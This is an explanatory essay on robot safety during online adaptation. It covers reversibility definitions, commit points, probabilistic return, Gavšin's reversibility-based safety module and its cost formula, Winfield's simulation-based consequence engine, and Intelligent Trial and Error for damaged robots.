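# Planning a Way Back Before a Robot Acts: Reversibility and Safe Trial-and-Error in Online Adaptation

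## What it means for a robot to have a way back

Online adaptation means changing a robot's behaviour while the robot is at work, instead of fixing it beforehand in a laboratory or simulator. Robots need it because the conditions they meet in use can differ from those assumed in their design. Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, gives two typical cases: the cues a robot learned to rely on disappear, or its sensors and motors wear out. In such conditions, a robot with fixed behaviour gets steadily worse, while one that adapts may recover, but it has to find out which changes help, mostly by trying them.

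A failed try can leave a robot stranded or broken, or leave a mess that it cannot clear up. Two precautions against this recur in robotics, automated planning (the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions) and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). In reversal planning, the robot looks for a route back before it carries out the plan that would make one necessary. In Popperian trial-and-error, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, it tests candidate actions against a model of the world and discards those that fail there before trying any for real. These ideas developed largely independently in the three fields, and the meaning of "a way back" varies among them.

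### Trying things with nobody there to reset

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In one common and simple method of online adaptation, the robot keeps the best controller it has found so far, makes a slightly altered copy at random, runs the copy for a while and scores it. If the copy scores better, it replaces the original.

Many of the altered controllers are ineffective, which Baldini lists among the method's main challenges. Even when the robot could vary only selected parameters of a controller designed in advance, it needed about four minutes to outperform robots that did not adapt. Most bad controllers only waste time, but one that does not respond to a precipice can drive the robot over it. Baldini knows of no work on online adaptation that prevents such a fall, and suspects that researchers in this small field have focused on what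 adaptation can achieve and neglected its risks. Neighbouring fields have more to offer on this problem.

Bertoni (2026), in *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots*, points out that a robot deployed on its own has no supervisor to catch it, as it would in a laboratory, and that a single accident can end its working life. Gathering information can be risky too. Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, give the example of a ship that must steer a zig-zag course to collect the data it needs for adapting, which it can do only when it is far from other objects.

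Much of this doesn't show up in simulation, because a simulated scene is easy to reset. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of making resets rare. They trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on simulated tasks such as "put this object on that dish". One model succeeded 65% of the time when the scene was reset for every task, 37% when it was reset every four tasks, and 0% when it was reset every 32. Between resets, the objects scattered and eventually ended up beyond the arm's reach, so every later attempt failed and the model learned nothing from it. For a second model, a script that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. These figures measure learning, not damage, but they suggest that the biggest problem for a robot without resets is the states it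 cannot get out of.

### A corridor as a graph

Planners need a precise description of the situation, which they call a state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines a state s as the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes, and it turns s into (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds. If each state is drawn as a point and each action as an arrow, a plan is a path along the arrows. Going back is difficult because the arrows have directions, so a path from one state to another does not guarantee a path back.

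Suppose a robot in a corridor is carrying a parcel that belongs on a shelf in a storeroom. The robot starts on its charger. A box as wide as the corridor stands ahead of it. The robot can push the box but not pull it, and one push moves the box to the end wall. On one side of the corridor, the floor drops by a step that the robot can roll down but cannot climb. The lower floor has its own charger but no other exit. The storeroom door is on the other side, and it locks behind anything that goes through. The storeroom has no charger.

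| State | Robot | Box | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | on the corridor charger | in its place | drive up to the box → N; roll down the step → L; go through the door → R |
| N | touching the box | in its place | back up → S; push → P |
| P | further along the corridor | at the end wall | back up → H |
| H | on the corridor charger | at the end wall | drive up to the box → P; step and door as from S |
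| L | on the lower floor, at the second charger | in its place | none that lead out |
| R | in the storeroom, door locked | in its place | put the parcel on the shelf → G |
| G | in the storeroom, parcel on the shelf | in its place | none |

(A complete graph would also contain copies of L, R and G with the box at the wall.)

The goal is G. The safe set contains the states where the robot can stay without harm, which are those with a charger (S, H and L). A dead end is a state from which the robot can reach neither the goal nor the safe set.

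### Four things that go by the name of going back

In the strictest sense, having a way back means being able to restore the exact earlier state. Faber and colleagues call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions, a reverse plan, leads from its result back to the state in which the robot took it. Driving up to the box is reversible because backing up leads from N to S, but pushing the box is not, because the robot cannot get to the far side to push it back.

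Exact restoration means returning both the robot and its surroundings to their original state, which makes it easy to fail. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a small grid world where a robot must move a box to get past. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or to the side, where the robot can push it back. But pushing the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it, so the original state is lost either way. A penalty based on whether the robot can restore that state is at its maximum in both cases, and gives the robot no reason to keep the box out of the corner.

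Whether a robot counts as having returned to an earlier state also depends on how finely that state is described. In *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026), a cheap robot arm practises two tasks that undo each other, putting a cube into a tray and taking it out again. The camera software distinguishes only "on the table", "in the tray" and "elsewhere", so the cube counts as back where it started even though it may lie a little differently each time. Reversing the task also can't recover the time spent or undo the wear on the arm. For practical purposes, an action is reversible if the robot can then restore the earlier state, as its planner describes it, with an acceptable amount of time and wear.

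A weaker form of return restores the robot's position but leaves the surroundings as they are. After pushing the box, the robot can back up to its charger and reach H, which differs from S only in where the box is. This is often worth doing. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm failed all five of its attempts to place the cube in the practice loop when each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, and sending the arm to a fixed home position between attempts corrected that fault. Wu and colleagues also found in simulation that returning only the arm between tasks added 25 percentage points to one model's success rate when the scene changed every four tasks, and 10 points when it changed every 32. Returning the arm does not put the objects back, however, and when the real cube ended up out of reach, a person had to fetch it.

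Under the third meaning, a robot has a way back if it can reach some safe state, whether or not it has been there before. Rolling down the step meets this condition. The robot cannot return to the corridor without help, and the parcel stays undelivered, but the robot can wait at the second charger until someone arrives. Krakovna and colleagues similarly divide earlier safety methods into those that keep the starting state within reach and those that keep a safe region within reach.

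The last condition is only that the robot avoid dead ends. Going through the door meets it, because the robot can still put the parcel on the shelf, even though it can no longer reach the corridor or either charger. After delivering the parcel, the robot stays in the locked room while its battery runs down.

| Action | Exact earlier state | Robot back in its place | Some safe state | No dead end |
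| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive up to the box | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Push the box | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Roll down the step | no | no | yes | yes |
| Go through the door | no | no | no | yes |

This neat ordering happens to hold in the corridor example, but it doesn't hold in general. If the push had torn the charger's cable out of the wall, the robot could have returned to its old position, but that position would no longer have been safe.

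Much confusion comes from papers that use the same words for different columns. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) calls a state safe if some path leads from it to the goal, and a dead end if none does. By that definition the storeroom is safe and the lower floor is a dead end, though the robot's owner would probably say the opposite. The definition suits a planner designed only to finish the task, but it fits badly where the robot is worth more than the parcel.

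The first and last columns are firmly connected, but only in one direction. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) proves that a solvable planning problem has no deadlocks if every action in it has an inverse. From any state it reaches, the robot can undo its steps one at a time until it is back at the start, where a plan exists. The converse fails, because pushing the box has no inverse, yet the robot can still go home and deliver the parcel.

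A return path usually disappears at a definite moment. The commit point of a plan is the last moment at which a return path exists, and it depends on the kind of return. In a plan to push the box and go home, the commit point for exact restoration is N, just before the push, but the robot can reach a charger throughout the plan. In the delivery plan S → R → G, the robot loses every return path at the door.

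Robots can easily pass a commit point without warning from the planner. A planner that must deliver the next action within a time limit examines only a limited number of states, then commits the robot to the most promising path among them. From S, a planner that looks one action ahead finds that R is closer to the shelf. It would have to look one action further to find that the only arrow out of R leads to the shelf, not back to the corridor. Cserna and colleagues point out that most planners of this type do not check what lies just past the edge of their search.

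### When return is a matter of chance

So far every arrow has led to exactly one state, but real wheels slip, so the same action can end in different states. Suppose that backing up from the box to the charger works in 80% of tries, leaves the robot where it was in 15%, and in the remaining 5% takes a wheel over the edge, so that the robot rolls unharmed down to the lower floor. A path from N to S still exists, so the robot "can return", but now we also need to know how probable the return is. The probability is 0.8 on the first try and 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 within two tries. With no limit on tries it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94, because every try that moves the robot ends either on the charger or on the lower floor.

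*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) calls a probability of this kind the "degree of reversibility", measured either within a set number of steps or with no step limit. Krakovna and colleagues define reachability from state x to state y with no step limit as R(x; y) = max P(N < ∞), where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y and the maximum is over all policies (rules for choosing an action in each state). In a world without chance, R is always 0 or 1.

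A robot that adapts by trying things makes a great many trips, so even a small risk of not getting back adds up. If the robot has a 0.94 probability of making it back from each trip to the box, the probability that it makes it back every time over fifty trips is 0.94 to the fiftieth power, or roughly 5%.

Chance affects the four meanings differently. The slip that prevents exact restoration leaves the robot beside a charger, so it still reaches the safe set with probability 1. In the door example, however, if the parcel falls behind the shelf one time in ten, then one delivery in ten ends in a true dead end, because the goal is out of reach and the room has no charger.

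Sometimes the probabilities are unknown. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses two cruder grades of reversibility that don't require them. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, the robot could get back with favourable outcomes from later actions. It is strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return, assuming that an action repeated forever will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes. With the open edge, the trip to the box is only weakly reversible. A rail along the edge would make it strongly reversible, because a failed try could then only stop short. Even with the rail, no fixed number of tries is certain to be enough, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much energy the return could use, and a robot with a finite battery needs that limit.

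A robot can also estimate the probability from its own history. The method in *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. It raises the entry slightly if the robot returns to that state within K steps and lowers it slightly if not. The entry reflects how often the robot did return, which may be well below how often it could have. Another drawback is that, in the corridor, the robot would learn about the lock by going through the door.

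Designers have responded in four ways. The strictest is to permit only actions that the robot can undo, which in the corridor rules out the push, the step and the door. Another is to run each candidate behaviour in a model first, so that the robot discovers the lock in a simulated storeroom. Engineers with a background in control theory tend to accept irreversible actions as long as a guaranteed path to the safe set exists at every moment. They would allow the step but not the door. Others expect the robot to get into trouble whatever the precautions, so they have it learn through practice a recovery policy, a behaviour whose only task is to bring it back to safety.

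## The view that a robot should do only what it can undo

A robot's designer normally writes a separate routine for each danger, such as hitting walls or falling down stairs. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl, in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (2007), proposed replacing these routines with a single rule against irreversible actions. They suspected that the actions people least want from a robot, such as those that damage it or its surroundings, are irreversible. Falling down stairs is bad because the robot can't climb back up, and pushing a door shut is bad if the robot can't open it. The general rule is closer to the reason falls are bad than a rule about stairs is, so it might also cover dangers the designer didn't anticipate.

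The rule doesn't refer to particular sensors either. The program only compares readings from before and after, so it should work just as well if someone swaps two sensors or reverses the sign of one. Kruusmaa and colleagues wrote their code without knowing where the sensors were. They also suggested checking whole plans for reversibility, for instance to guarantee that a robot can get home.

### When a move counts as undone

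The basic unit of Kruusmaa and colleagues' method is a "reversibility", a pair of state-action pairs, ((s, a), (s′, ā)). Action a leads from state s to state s′, and action ā should lead back. If a is "drive ten steps forward", ā is "drive ten steps back". The reversibility holds strongly if taking ā in s′ always leads to s, and weakly if s is only one of the possible results. Kruusmaa and colleagues used the strong version, which is stricter than the strong reversibility of Canonaco and colleagues because the robot gets only one try at returning to s.

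Real sensors rarely give exactly the same readings twice, so "back in s" has to mean "close enough to s". The program adds up the differences between the two sets of readings, and the reversibility holds if the total is below a threshold.

The paper's second author developed the idea further in a doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011, using the Estonian spelling of the name). The thesis gives the example of a robot with a single distance sensor at the front. The robot can drive ten steps forward or ten steps back, steps and distances are in the same unit, and the threshold is 0.5.

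| Distance to the wall at the start | After ten steps forward | After ten steps back | Difference from the start | Does the reversibility hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 | no |

In the second case the robot reaches the wall after eight steps, and its motors stall or its wheels spin for the last two. It then backs up the full ten steps and stops 10 units from the wall. If the obstacle is a light box, the robot pushes it two units, backs up and also ends up 10 units from it. A robot that avoids moves it can't undo by backing up will avoid hitting walls and pushing boxes, even though its program doesn't describe either.

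To judge a new move, the robot looks for a similar starting point in its memory. At 11.5 units from the wall, it is within 0.5 of the remembered start at 12, so it expects that it can undo the move. At 9 units, it would have no similar start to judge from.

The failed reversal in this example left the robot slightly further from the wall, which is arguably a better position. Gavšin accounts for this by allowing an asymmetric distance measure, so that a change for the better can count for less than a change for the worse. But then someone has to define "worse", which the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also doesn't distinguish changes the robot caused from changes it didn't. If a person steps in front of the sensor between the two moves, the robot will record its own harmless move as irreversible.

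Which moves count as reversible depends on the sensors too. If a robot has only wheel counters, every move counts as reversible, because the counters return to zero after ten steps forward and ten back, whatever happened in between. Kruusmaa and colleagues gave their robot a list of reversals that always held according to the wheel counters, then added proximity sensors and had the robot test which reversals now failed. The failures generally corresponded to collisions.

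### A small robot in a box

The robot was a Khepera II, a cylinder about 7 cm across with a ring of eight proximity sensors. It ran in a rectangular box and in a triangular one only slightly larger than the robot, where collisions were more likely. In the one-dimensional runs it could take short or long steps forward or back, and in the two-dimensional runs it could also turn. It repeatedly made a random move, then the supposed reverse of that move, then another random move that took it somewhere new.

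After each move and its reverse, the program stored how much the readings had changed. To predict the result of a new move, it found the most similar state in which the robot had made the same move, and predicted a collision if the reversal had failed there. Kruusmaa and colleagues compared this program with a simple reinforcement learning program that worked from the same sequence of moves. The learning program received a reward proportional to the distance driven, up to 6 points for a long step, and lost 5 points for a collision, which it could detect directly from the stalled motors.

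In one dimension, both programs were predicting about 80% of outcomes correctly within 200–300 steps. In two dimensions, they took about 1,900–2,100 steps to level off, and reinforcement learning was slightly faster in the triangular box. This is a respectable result for the reversibility program, which could test a reversal only once every three moves and had no direct information about collisions.

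This result is weaker than it looks, though, because Kruusmaa and colleagues don't report how many of the moves ended in a collision. If one in five did, a program that always predicted "no collision" would also have been right 80% of the time. The robot moved at random throughout, and neither program steered it. The experiment therefore shows that failed reversals are a usable sign of collisions, but it is an inference that a robot would avoid obstacles by acting on them. The robot also had to run into walls repeatedly to learn this, which is fine for a 7 cm robot in a cardboard box but would be a very bad way for a robot to learn about stairs.

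The most interesting result came about by accident, when the wheels occasionally got stuck on the uneven floor of the triangular box, at around steps 1,400–1,700 in the one-dimensional run and 3,700–4,100 in the two-dimensional one. The reversibility program's accuracy dropped sharply, and reinforcement learning seemed to recover better. When a stuck robot tries to drive forward and then back, it ends where it started, with the same proximity readings. The wheel counters didn't reveal the problem, because the software recorded a stalled move as a completed one. Every move therefore looked reversible, and the program predicted no collisions while the motors were stalling.

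Kruusmaa and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their scoring, which treated every stalled motor as a collision. This is a reasonable explanation, because the program was meant to identify irreversible moves and the stalled moves changed nothing. But a rule against irreversible actions should prevent getting stuck as one of its main purposes, and a robot that is already stuck still satisfies the rule.

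Gavšin later repeated the comparison in simulation, with a Khepera and the much larger Scitos G5, a wheeled research robot. This time the comparison was with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each pair of state and action. Both programs started at 20–40% correct predictions and reached 70–90% after 3,900 steps, with the reversibility program about 10% behind on the Khepera and 5% behind on the Scitos. A real Scitos that started with 4,000 steps of simulated experience was right roughly 65–75% of the time at first, and about 80% or more after 900 more steps. Simulated practice can therefore replace many of the real collisions, but the robot still has to learn from real experience whatever the simulation got wrong.

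These later tests also weakened the claim that the rule needs no knowledge of the robot. Gavšin chose the thresholds by hand, using statistics from the test run itself. The distance measure weighted all sensors equally, so adding a sensor that reports the current time would have made the method almost useless without further tuning. Gavšin concedes in the thesis that the same code could not simply be moved from one robot to another.

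Someone also has to specify which action undoes which. Gavšin tried to learn this from data as well, by having a simulated Scitos make random moves and turns in a large room with nothing to hit. Comparing the laser scans before and after each pair of consecutive actions produced the rule that a move or turn of −X undoes one of X. Combinations of a move and a turn produced no rule. Turns changed the scans about ten times as much as moves did, so even this easy case needed two thresholds, which Gavšin again set by hand.

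### From a rule to a safety module

A robot whose only rule is to avoid irreversible actions can comply by doing nothing, and Gavšin expects that it would do so in most environments. Some irreversible actions are also the robot's purpose, such as a robot vacuum cleaner cleaning the floor.

The thesis therefore keeps the rule only as a backup. It becomes part of a safety module, a piece of software that the robot's control program must consult before every action. The procedure is as follows:

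1. The control program sends the module the current state s and a proposed action a.
2. The module checks the designer's rules. A rule can permit the action, forbid it, or add a follow-up such as telling the user that the robot has moved something. If a rule applies, the module goes no further.
3. If no rule applies, the module looks for an undo-path, which is a sequence of actions that should restore s after a, and predicts the cost.
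4. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the module treats the action as irreversible and forbids it. The control program must then propose another action.
5. If the cost is acceptable, the robot carries out the action and then the undo-path.

Suppose a cleaning robot is about to push a chair aside to clean beneath it. If the designer has forbidden pushing chairs, the robot leaves the chair alone. If there is no such rule, the module looks for a way to drive around the chair and push it back. The robot may push the chair if such a route exists and isn't too slow, too error-prone or too demanding on the battery, but it must then put the chair back.

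Under step 5, the robot undoes every change it is allowed to make unless a rule provides otherwise. For example, a robot that had just put a parcel on a shelf would take it down again if it could. The designer's rules therefore have to cover the task itself as well as the known dangers, and the reversibility check covers the rest.

The remaining situations are, by design, those the designer did not foresee. To find an undo-path in one of them, the module has to predict the effects of the robot's actions using a simulator that the designer built with other situations in mind. Gavšin accepts that the quality of the simulation, planning and state recognition limits the method. A less demanding use of the principle is to break ties. A robot with several unexplored routes of the same length can take the one along which it can always come back.

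### The price of an unlikely return

The cost calculation in the thesis has a flaw, at least as printed. For a path p that begins with action a, Gavšin defines the cost as

C_p(s, a) = min Σ R_i · P_i

where R_i is the cost of the i-th action as a negative number, P_i is the probability of that action's outcome, and the minimum is over the outcomes that end back in s. The module takes the path with the highest C_p, which is the cheapest round trip, and treats the action as reversible if that value is at least −20. If no path leads back, the value is −∞.

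Multiplying costs by probabilities gives an average only if the sum includes every outcome. This formula omits the outcomes in which the return fails, so a less likely return adds less to the total. Suppose pushing a box costs 12 and always works, while pushing it back costs another 12 and works with probability p. The formula then gives −(12 + 12p).

| Probability that the return works | Value from the formula | Decision with a threshold of −20 | Average cost if the robot keeps trying |
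| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −24 | forbidden | 24 |
| 0.5 | −18 | allowed | 36 |
| 0.1 | −13.2 | allowed | 132 |
| 0 | −∞ | forbidden | no return |

(The last column assumes that the robot can repeat a failed return at the same cost, so that it needs 1/p tries on average.)

So the module blocks the push when the return is certain and allows it when the return fails nine times out of ten. Getting back takes more effort as the return becomes less likely to succeed, but the formula's estimate of that effort falls.

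This probably did little harm in the thesis's experiments, because the threshold hardly mattered there. Each action's cost was its length in metres or its angle in radians, multiplied by 100 if the robot hit a wall. The highest-cost action without a collision was a 60-degree turn, at about 1.05, and a path could contain at most 14 actions, so no collision-free path could cost more than about 14.7. With a threshold of 20, the module was in effect checking whether any way back avoided a serious collision. The weighting could still distort that check. Driving 0.6 m into a wall has a cost of 60, enough to rule out a path, but a one-in-ten chance of that collision adds only 6.

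Canonaco and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out probabilities. Their weak reversal budget covers the least demanding recovery that could work, and their strong budget covers the worst case of a recovery that is guaranteed to work. In the box example, undoing the push has a weak budget of 12 even if the return works only one time in a million, but it has a finite strong budget only if the return always works.

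Their example is a shopping program in which every action costs 1, except returning goods, which costs 10. Adding an item to the basket has a strong budget of 1. Placing an order is harder to undo. Getting back to a full basket costs 3 if the shop has not yet shipped the item and 12 if it has, including the cost of finding the item again and putting it back in the basket. But the item can become unavailable before the program adds it, and this can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no limit. A designer who wants to cap the cost of a mistake needs the strong budget, but that standard may allow a robot with slipping wheels to do very little. Gavšin had estimates of the probabilities and could have calculated a proper average as a reasonable compromise.

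### Covering a floor with something in the way

In the 2007 experiment, a robot that pushed an object and backed away recorded a failed reversal. Kruusmaa and colleagues had already pointed out that the robot could instead look for a longer sequence of actions to go behind the object and push it back. Gavšin tested this on the Scitos, with a round object half a metre in front of the robot's centre and a forward move of 0.6 m. The shortest round trips took 11 actions, and a computer with a graphics card needed about 10 seconds to go through all the sequences of that length.

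The robot could undo pushes made with its front, but a push was harder to undo when the robot caught the object with its side and the object slid away. Once the simulation included the walls of the room, the module also rejected pushes, such as those into a corner, that left the robot no space to get behind the object. It would reject pushing the box in the corridor for the same reason.

The main test imitated a robot vacuum cleaner. The Scitos had to visit 80 half-metre cells, row by row, in a 5-by-4-metre area that contained one movable object. Gavšin compared three modes, with five runs of each in a real room and five in a simulated copy. In the first mode the robot could do anything, and in the second it could not move the object. In the third the designer set no rules, so every decision depended on the reversibility check.

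| Mode | Cells missed | Where the object ended up | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything allowed | none | 1.5–1.9 m from its start, on average | fastest |
| Obstacle avoidance | one to four | almost where it started | at least 50% longer |
| Reversibility | none | very close to its start | 3–10% longer |

The reversibility mode covered the whole floor, as the unrestricted mode did, and left the room almost as tidy as obstacle avoidance did, with only a small loss of time. The time comparison is a little unfair to obstacle avoidance, because in that mode the robot tried a blocked cell many times from different positions before skipping it. A program that skipped blocked cells sooner would have finished faster, but it would still have missed the cells under the object.

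The 3–10% also excludes a lot of preparation. The robot first made random moves to collect statistics on how its actions affected its own position and the object's. Gavšin built a simulator from these data and adjusted it by hand until the simulated pushes resembled the real ones. A computer then searched for round trips for hundreds of possible object positions, spaced 3 cm apart on a grid. This took about one hour for the simulated room and four hours for the real one.

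The search went through the possible sequences of up to 14 actions. With six actions to choose from, there are about 13 billion ways to complete a 14-action sequence after its first step, and each further action multiplies the number by six. While the robot was running, the module tried at most 8,192 of the stored paths for each decision, simulating them again to account for walls and other fixed obstacles. If the only way back was longer than 14 actions, the module would have treated the push as irreversible.

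All this preparation was for one object. The program had the object's approximate radius in advance, and nothing else in the room was round. Because the object was round, the robot didn't have to turn it back to face its original direction, as it would with a chair. The paper on this test, which the thesis reprints, calls the set-up "somewhat idealized".

More recent work suggests that undoing a push is still difficult. A robot arm that has pushed a cube can't bring it back by retracing its movement, because it never had hold of the cube. In *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning*, Yildirim, Rauso and colleagues (2026) used a planner to make a simulated arm pick up the cube and put it back roughly where it had been. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then corrected the position. With the planner alone, the arm got the cube to within 1 cm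 of its starting point in one run out of ten. With the controller added, it succeeded in nine out of ten, with an average error of 1.4 mm.

The planner is probably better than these figures suggest. The test included a disturbance of up to 2 cm at the handover between planner and controller, which may explain much of the planner's average error of 17 mm. Random movements after the planner had finished succeeded in five runs out of ten, so success over the last centimetre depended partly on chance. Yildirim and colleagues tested only one task, and they specified the conditions for a successful return by hand.

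The same kind of choice had a large effect on the floor test. The state included only the object's position, so any move that left the object alone counted as reversible and needed no undo-path. This makes sense on an open floor, but with the same state description, the module would let the corridor robot go through the self-locking storeroom door, because no object moves. Gavšin gives a robot trapped behind a locked door as an example of what the rule should prevent. The rule would prevent this only if the designer had thought to include the robot's position and the lock in the state, and a designer who had thought of that could also have written a rule about doors.

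## The view that bad plans should fail in a model before they are tried

Kruusmaa's robot had to hit walls to learn about them. A robot with a good enough simulator could instead test each candidate action in simulation first and drop the ones that end badly. Gavšin's safety module used its simulator to look for ways of undoing an action, whereas this approach first checks whether the action does any harm.

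### Hypotheses that die in our stead

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked living things by how they come up with behaviours and test them, a scheme he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). Darwinian creatures are at the bottom. Their behaviour is fixed at birth, and natural selection tests the whole organism. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that work. This works as long as no early error kills them. Popperian creatures rule out the worst options in their heads before acting, which Dennett, crediting Popper, says "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

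Dennett gives no reference for the phrase. A likely source is Popper's lecture "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind". Popper gave the lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, on 8 November 1977, according to the catalogue of the Hoover Institution's *Popper (Sir Karl R.) papers, 1928-1995*. *Dialectica* printed it in 1978, according to a blog post by Matt (2010), *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution*.

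A robot that alters its controller at random and keeps what works is Skinnerian, and it has to drive off a cliff to learn that doing so is harmful. Dennett quotes the computer scientist John Holland, who says that an internal model lets a system avoid acts that would lead irretrievably to disaster, such as stepping off a cliff. The model also lets the system find "stage-setting" moves, which have no immediate benefit but make a better move possible later. Securing a return path before setting out would be one such move.

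Dennett argues that a creature can weed out bad actions in advance only if it has an inner environment that holds a lot of information about the outer one. Actions that succeed in the inner environment must usually be ones that would succeed in the world, though it need not be a replica. This condition can be hard for a robot's model to meet during online adaptation, because the robot often has to adapt after a motor has worn out or a leg has come off, and the model may still describe the robot as it was before.

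### A simulator inside the robot

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, set out to build an artificial Popperian creature. His 2014 article for the robotics site Robohub, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, describes a program called a consequence engine, which simulates each of the robot's possible next actions. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary control program and blocks actions with bad consequences. The designer decides what counts as bad, which could mean unsafe, unethical or contrary to an industrial standard.

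Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, used the engine to steer a small wheeled robot past other moving robots. The engine repeats the following loop about twice a second:

1. A tracking system reports the position and direction of every robot.
2. The engine takes the next action from a list. Each action is "drive to this point, avoiding obstacles", and the points form a grid of six by three.
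3. The simulator predicts the paths of all the robots if the robot takes that action, including how the others would react to the walls and to each other.
4. The engine labels the action dangerous if any other robot comes within 22 cm at any time.
5. Each action has a base value, which is higher for points nearer the goal and slightly lower for points off the direct route. If the action is dangerous, the engine subtracts a penalty about 100 times as large as the highest base value.
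6. Once the engine has scored all the actions, the robot starts on the one with the highest score. Half a second later, the engine discards its predictions and begins again.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. At top speed, the robot travelled about a metre in 10 seconds. To save time, the simulator ignored points and robots outside an area around the robot. In practice, it ran about nine simulations per cycle.

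Prediction errors grow as the robot looks further ahead, and if the simulation runs long enough, almost every action leads to a dangerous encounter, leaving the robot with no acceptable option. Blum and colleagues therefore let the look-ahead vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. It grew by 50% after a safe prediction, while after a dangerous one it shrank by 20% and the engine reran the simulation. As a result, an action can be reclassified from dangerous to safe merely because the shorter simulation ends before the danger occurs.

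The penalty in step 5 has a similar gap because it is the same for every dangerous action, however close the encounter would be. If all the actions are dangerous, the penalties cancel out and the robot picks whichever one is best for its task.

### Five robots in the way

Six robots shared an arena 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One had to drive 2 m from end to end. The other five stood in for people who walk while looking at their phones. They started in random positions and drove straight until their sensors detected an obstacle. Blum and colleagues compared the engine with a baseline in which the robot drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation, using the same starting positions for both.

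| | Real, baseline | Real, with engine | Simulated, baseline | Simulated, with engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.05% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With the engine, the real robot spent about a twelfth as much of its time too close to others, but it drove 37% further and took 61% longer. The comparison favours the engine in two ways. First, the engine had every robot's position from an overhead tracking system, while the baseline robot could not detect another robot 22 cm away and so could not have kept the required distance. A robot that used the same tracking data simply to steer away from its neighbours might have done much better than the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from prediction. Second, 22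 cm was close to the largest required distance at which the robot could still get through. The baseline's share of dangerous time rises steadily with the required distance, while the engine's stays low until the gaps become too narrow, so the difference between them is greatest near 22 cm.

In the simulated runs, the engine's internal simulator was the same program as the "world", so its model was close to perfect. With real robots, the share of time spent in danger was about six times as high, even though the engine had the other robots' exact control program and very precise positions. Blum and colleagues excluded the 10–20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or another robot. They also measured the prediction error directly, and it grew the further ahead the engine predicted. They attribute most of this growth to the tracking system, whose coordinates were rotated by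 about 3 degrees relative to the arena. This rotation is harmless over a few centimetres but adds up over a metre, and it affects every simulated path in the same way.

The loop doesn't check whether the robot can get back. That hardly matters in an open arena, where the robot can almost always turn round. It would matter for the robot with the parcel, because going through the self-locking door causes no collision and brings the robot closer to the shelf. The engine would score this move highly even if its simulator modelled the lock perfectly, unless the designer had listed being locked in as a danger.

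### Learning to walk on five legs

The consequence engine relies on its simulator being right and never corrects it. Two earlier systems for damaged robots start with a simulator that is certainly wrong because it models the undamaged robot. They correct its predictions through real trials.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tests a method called Intelligent Trial and Error on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Before the robot goes to work, a computer simulates the intact robot and builds a map of ways to walk. It sorts gaits into types by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type. One map took 40 million simulated evaluations and about two weeks on one computer, and contained about 13,000 gaits.

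When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result and adjusts its predictions for similar gaits. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known ones and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The new prediction for a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(p − P(χ))

where P(x) is the speed from the map, χ stands for the gaits tried so far, and p for their measured speeds. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each gait tried, and K contains the similarities among those gaits, with an allowance for measurement noise. After a single trial without noise, the formula simply adds the error of that trial multiplied by the similarity.

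Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.06 m/s, a shortfall of 0.24 m/s. Gait B has a predicted speed of 0.28 m/s and a similarity to A of 0.5, so its prediction drops by half the shortfall, to 0.16 m/s. Gait C is unlike A, so its prediction stays at 0.25 m/s. The robot tries C next because the method selects for high predicted speed and high uncertainty, and C is higher than B on both. The robot stops searching when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best prediction for any gait.

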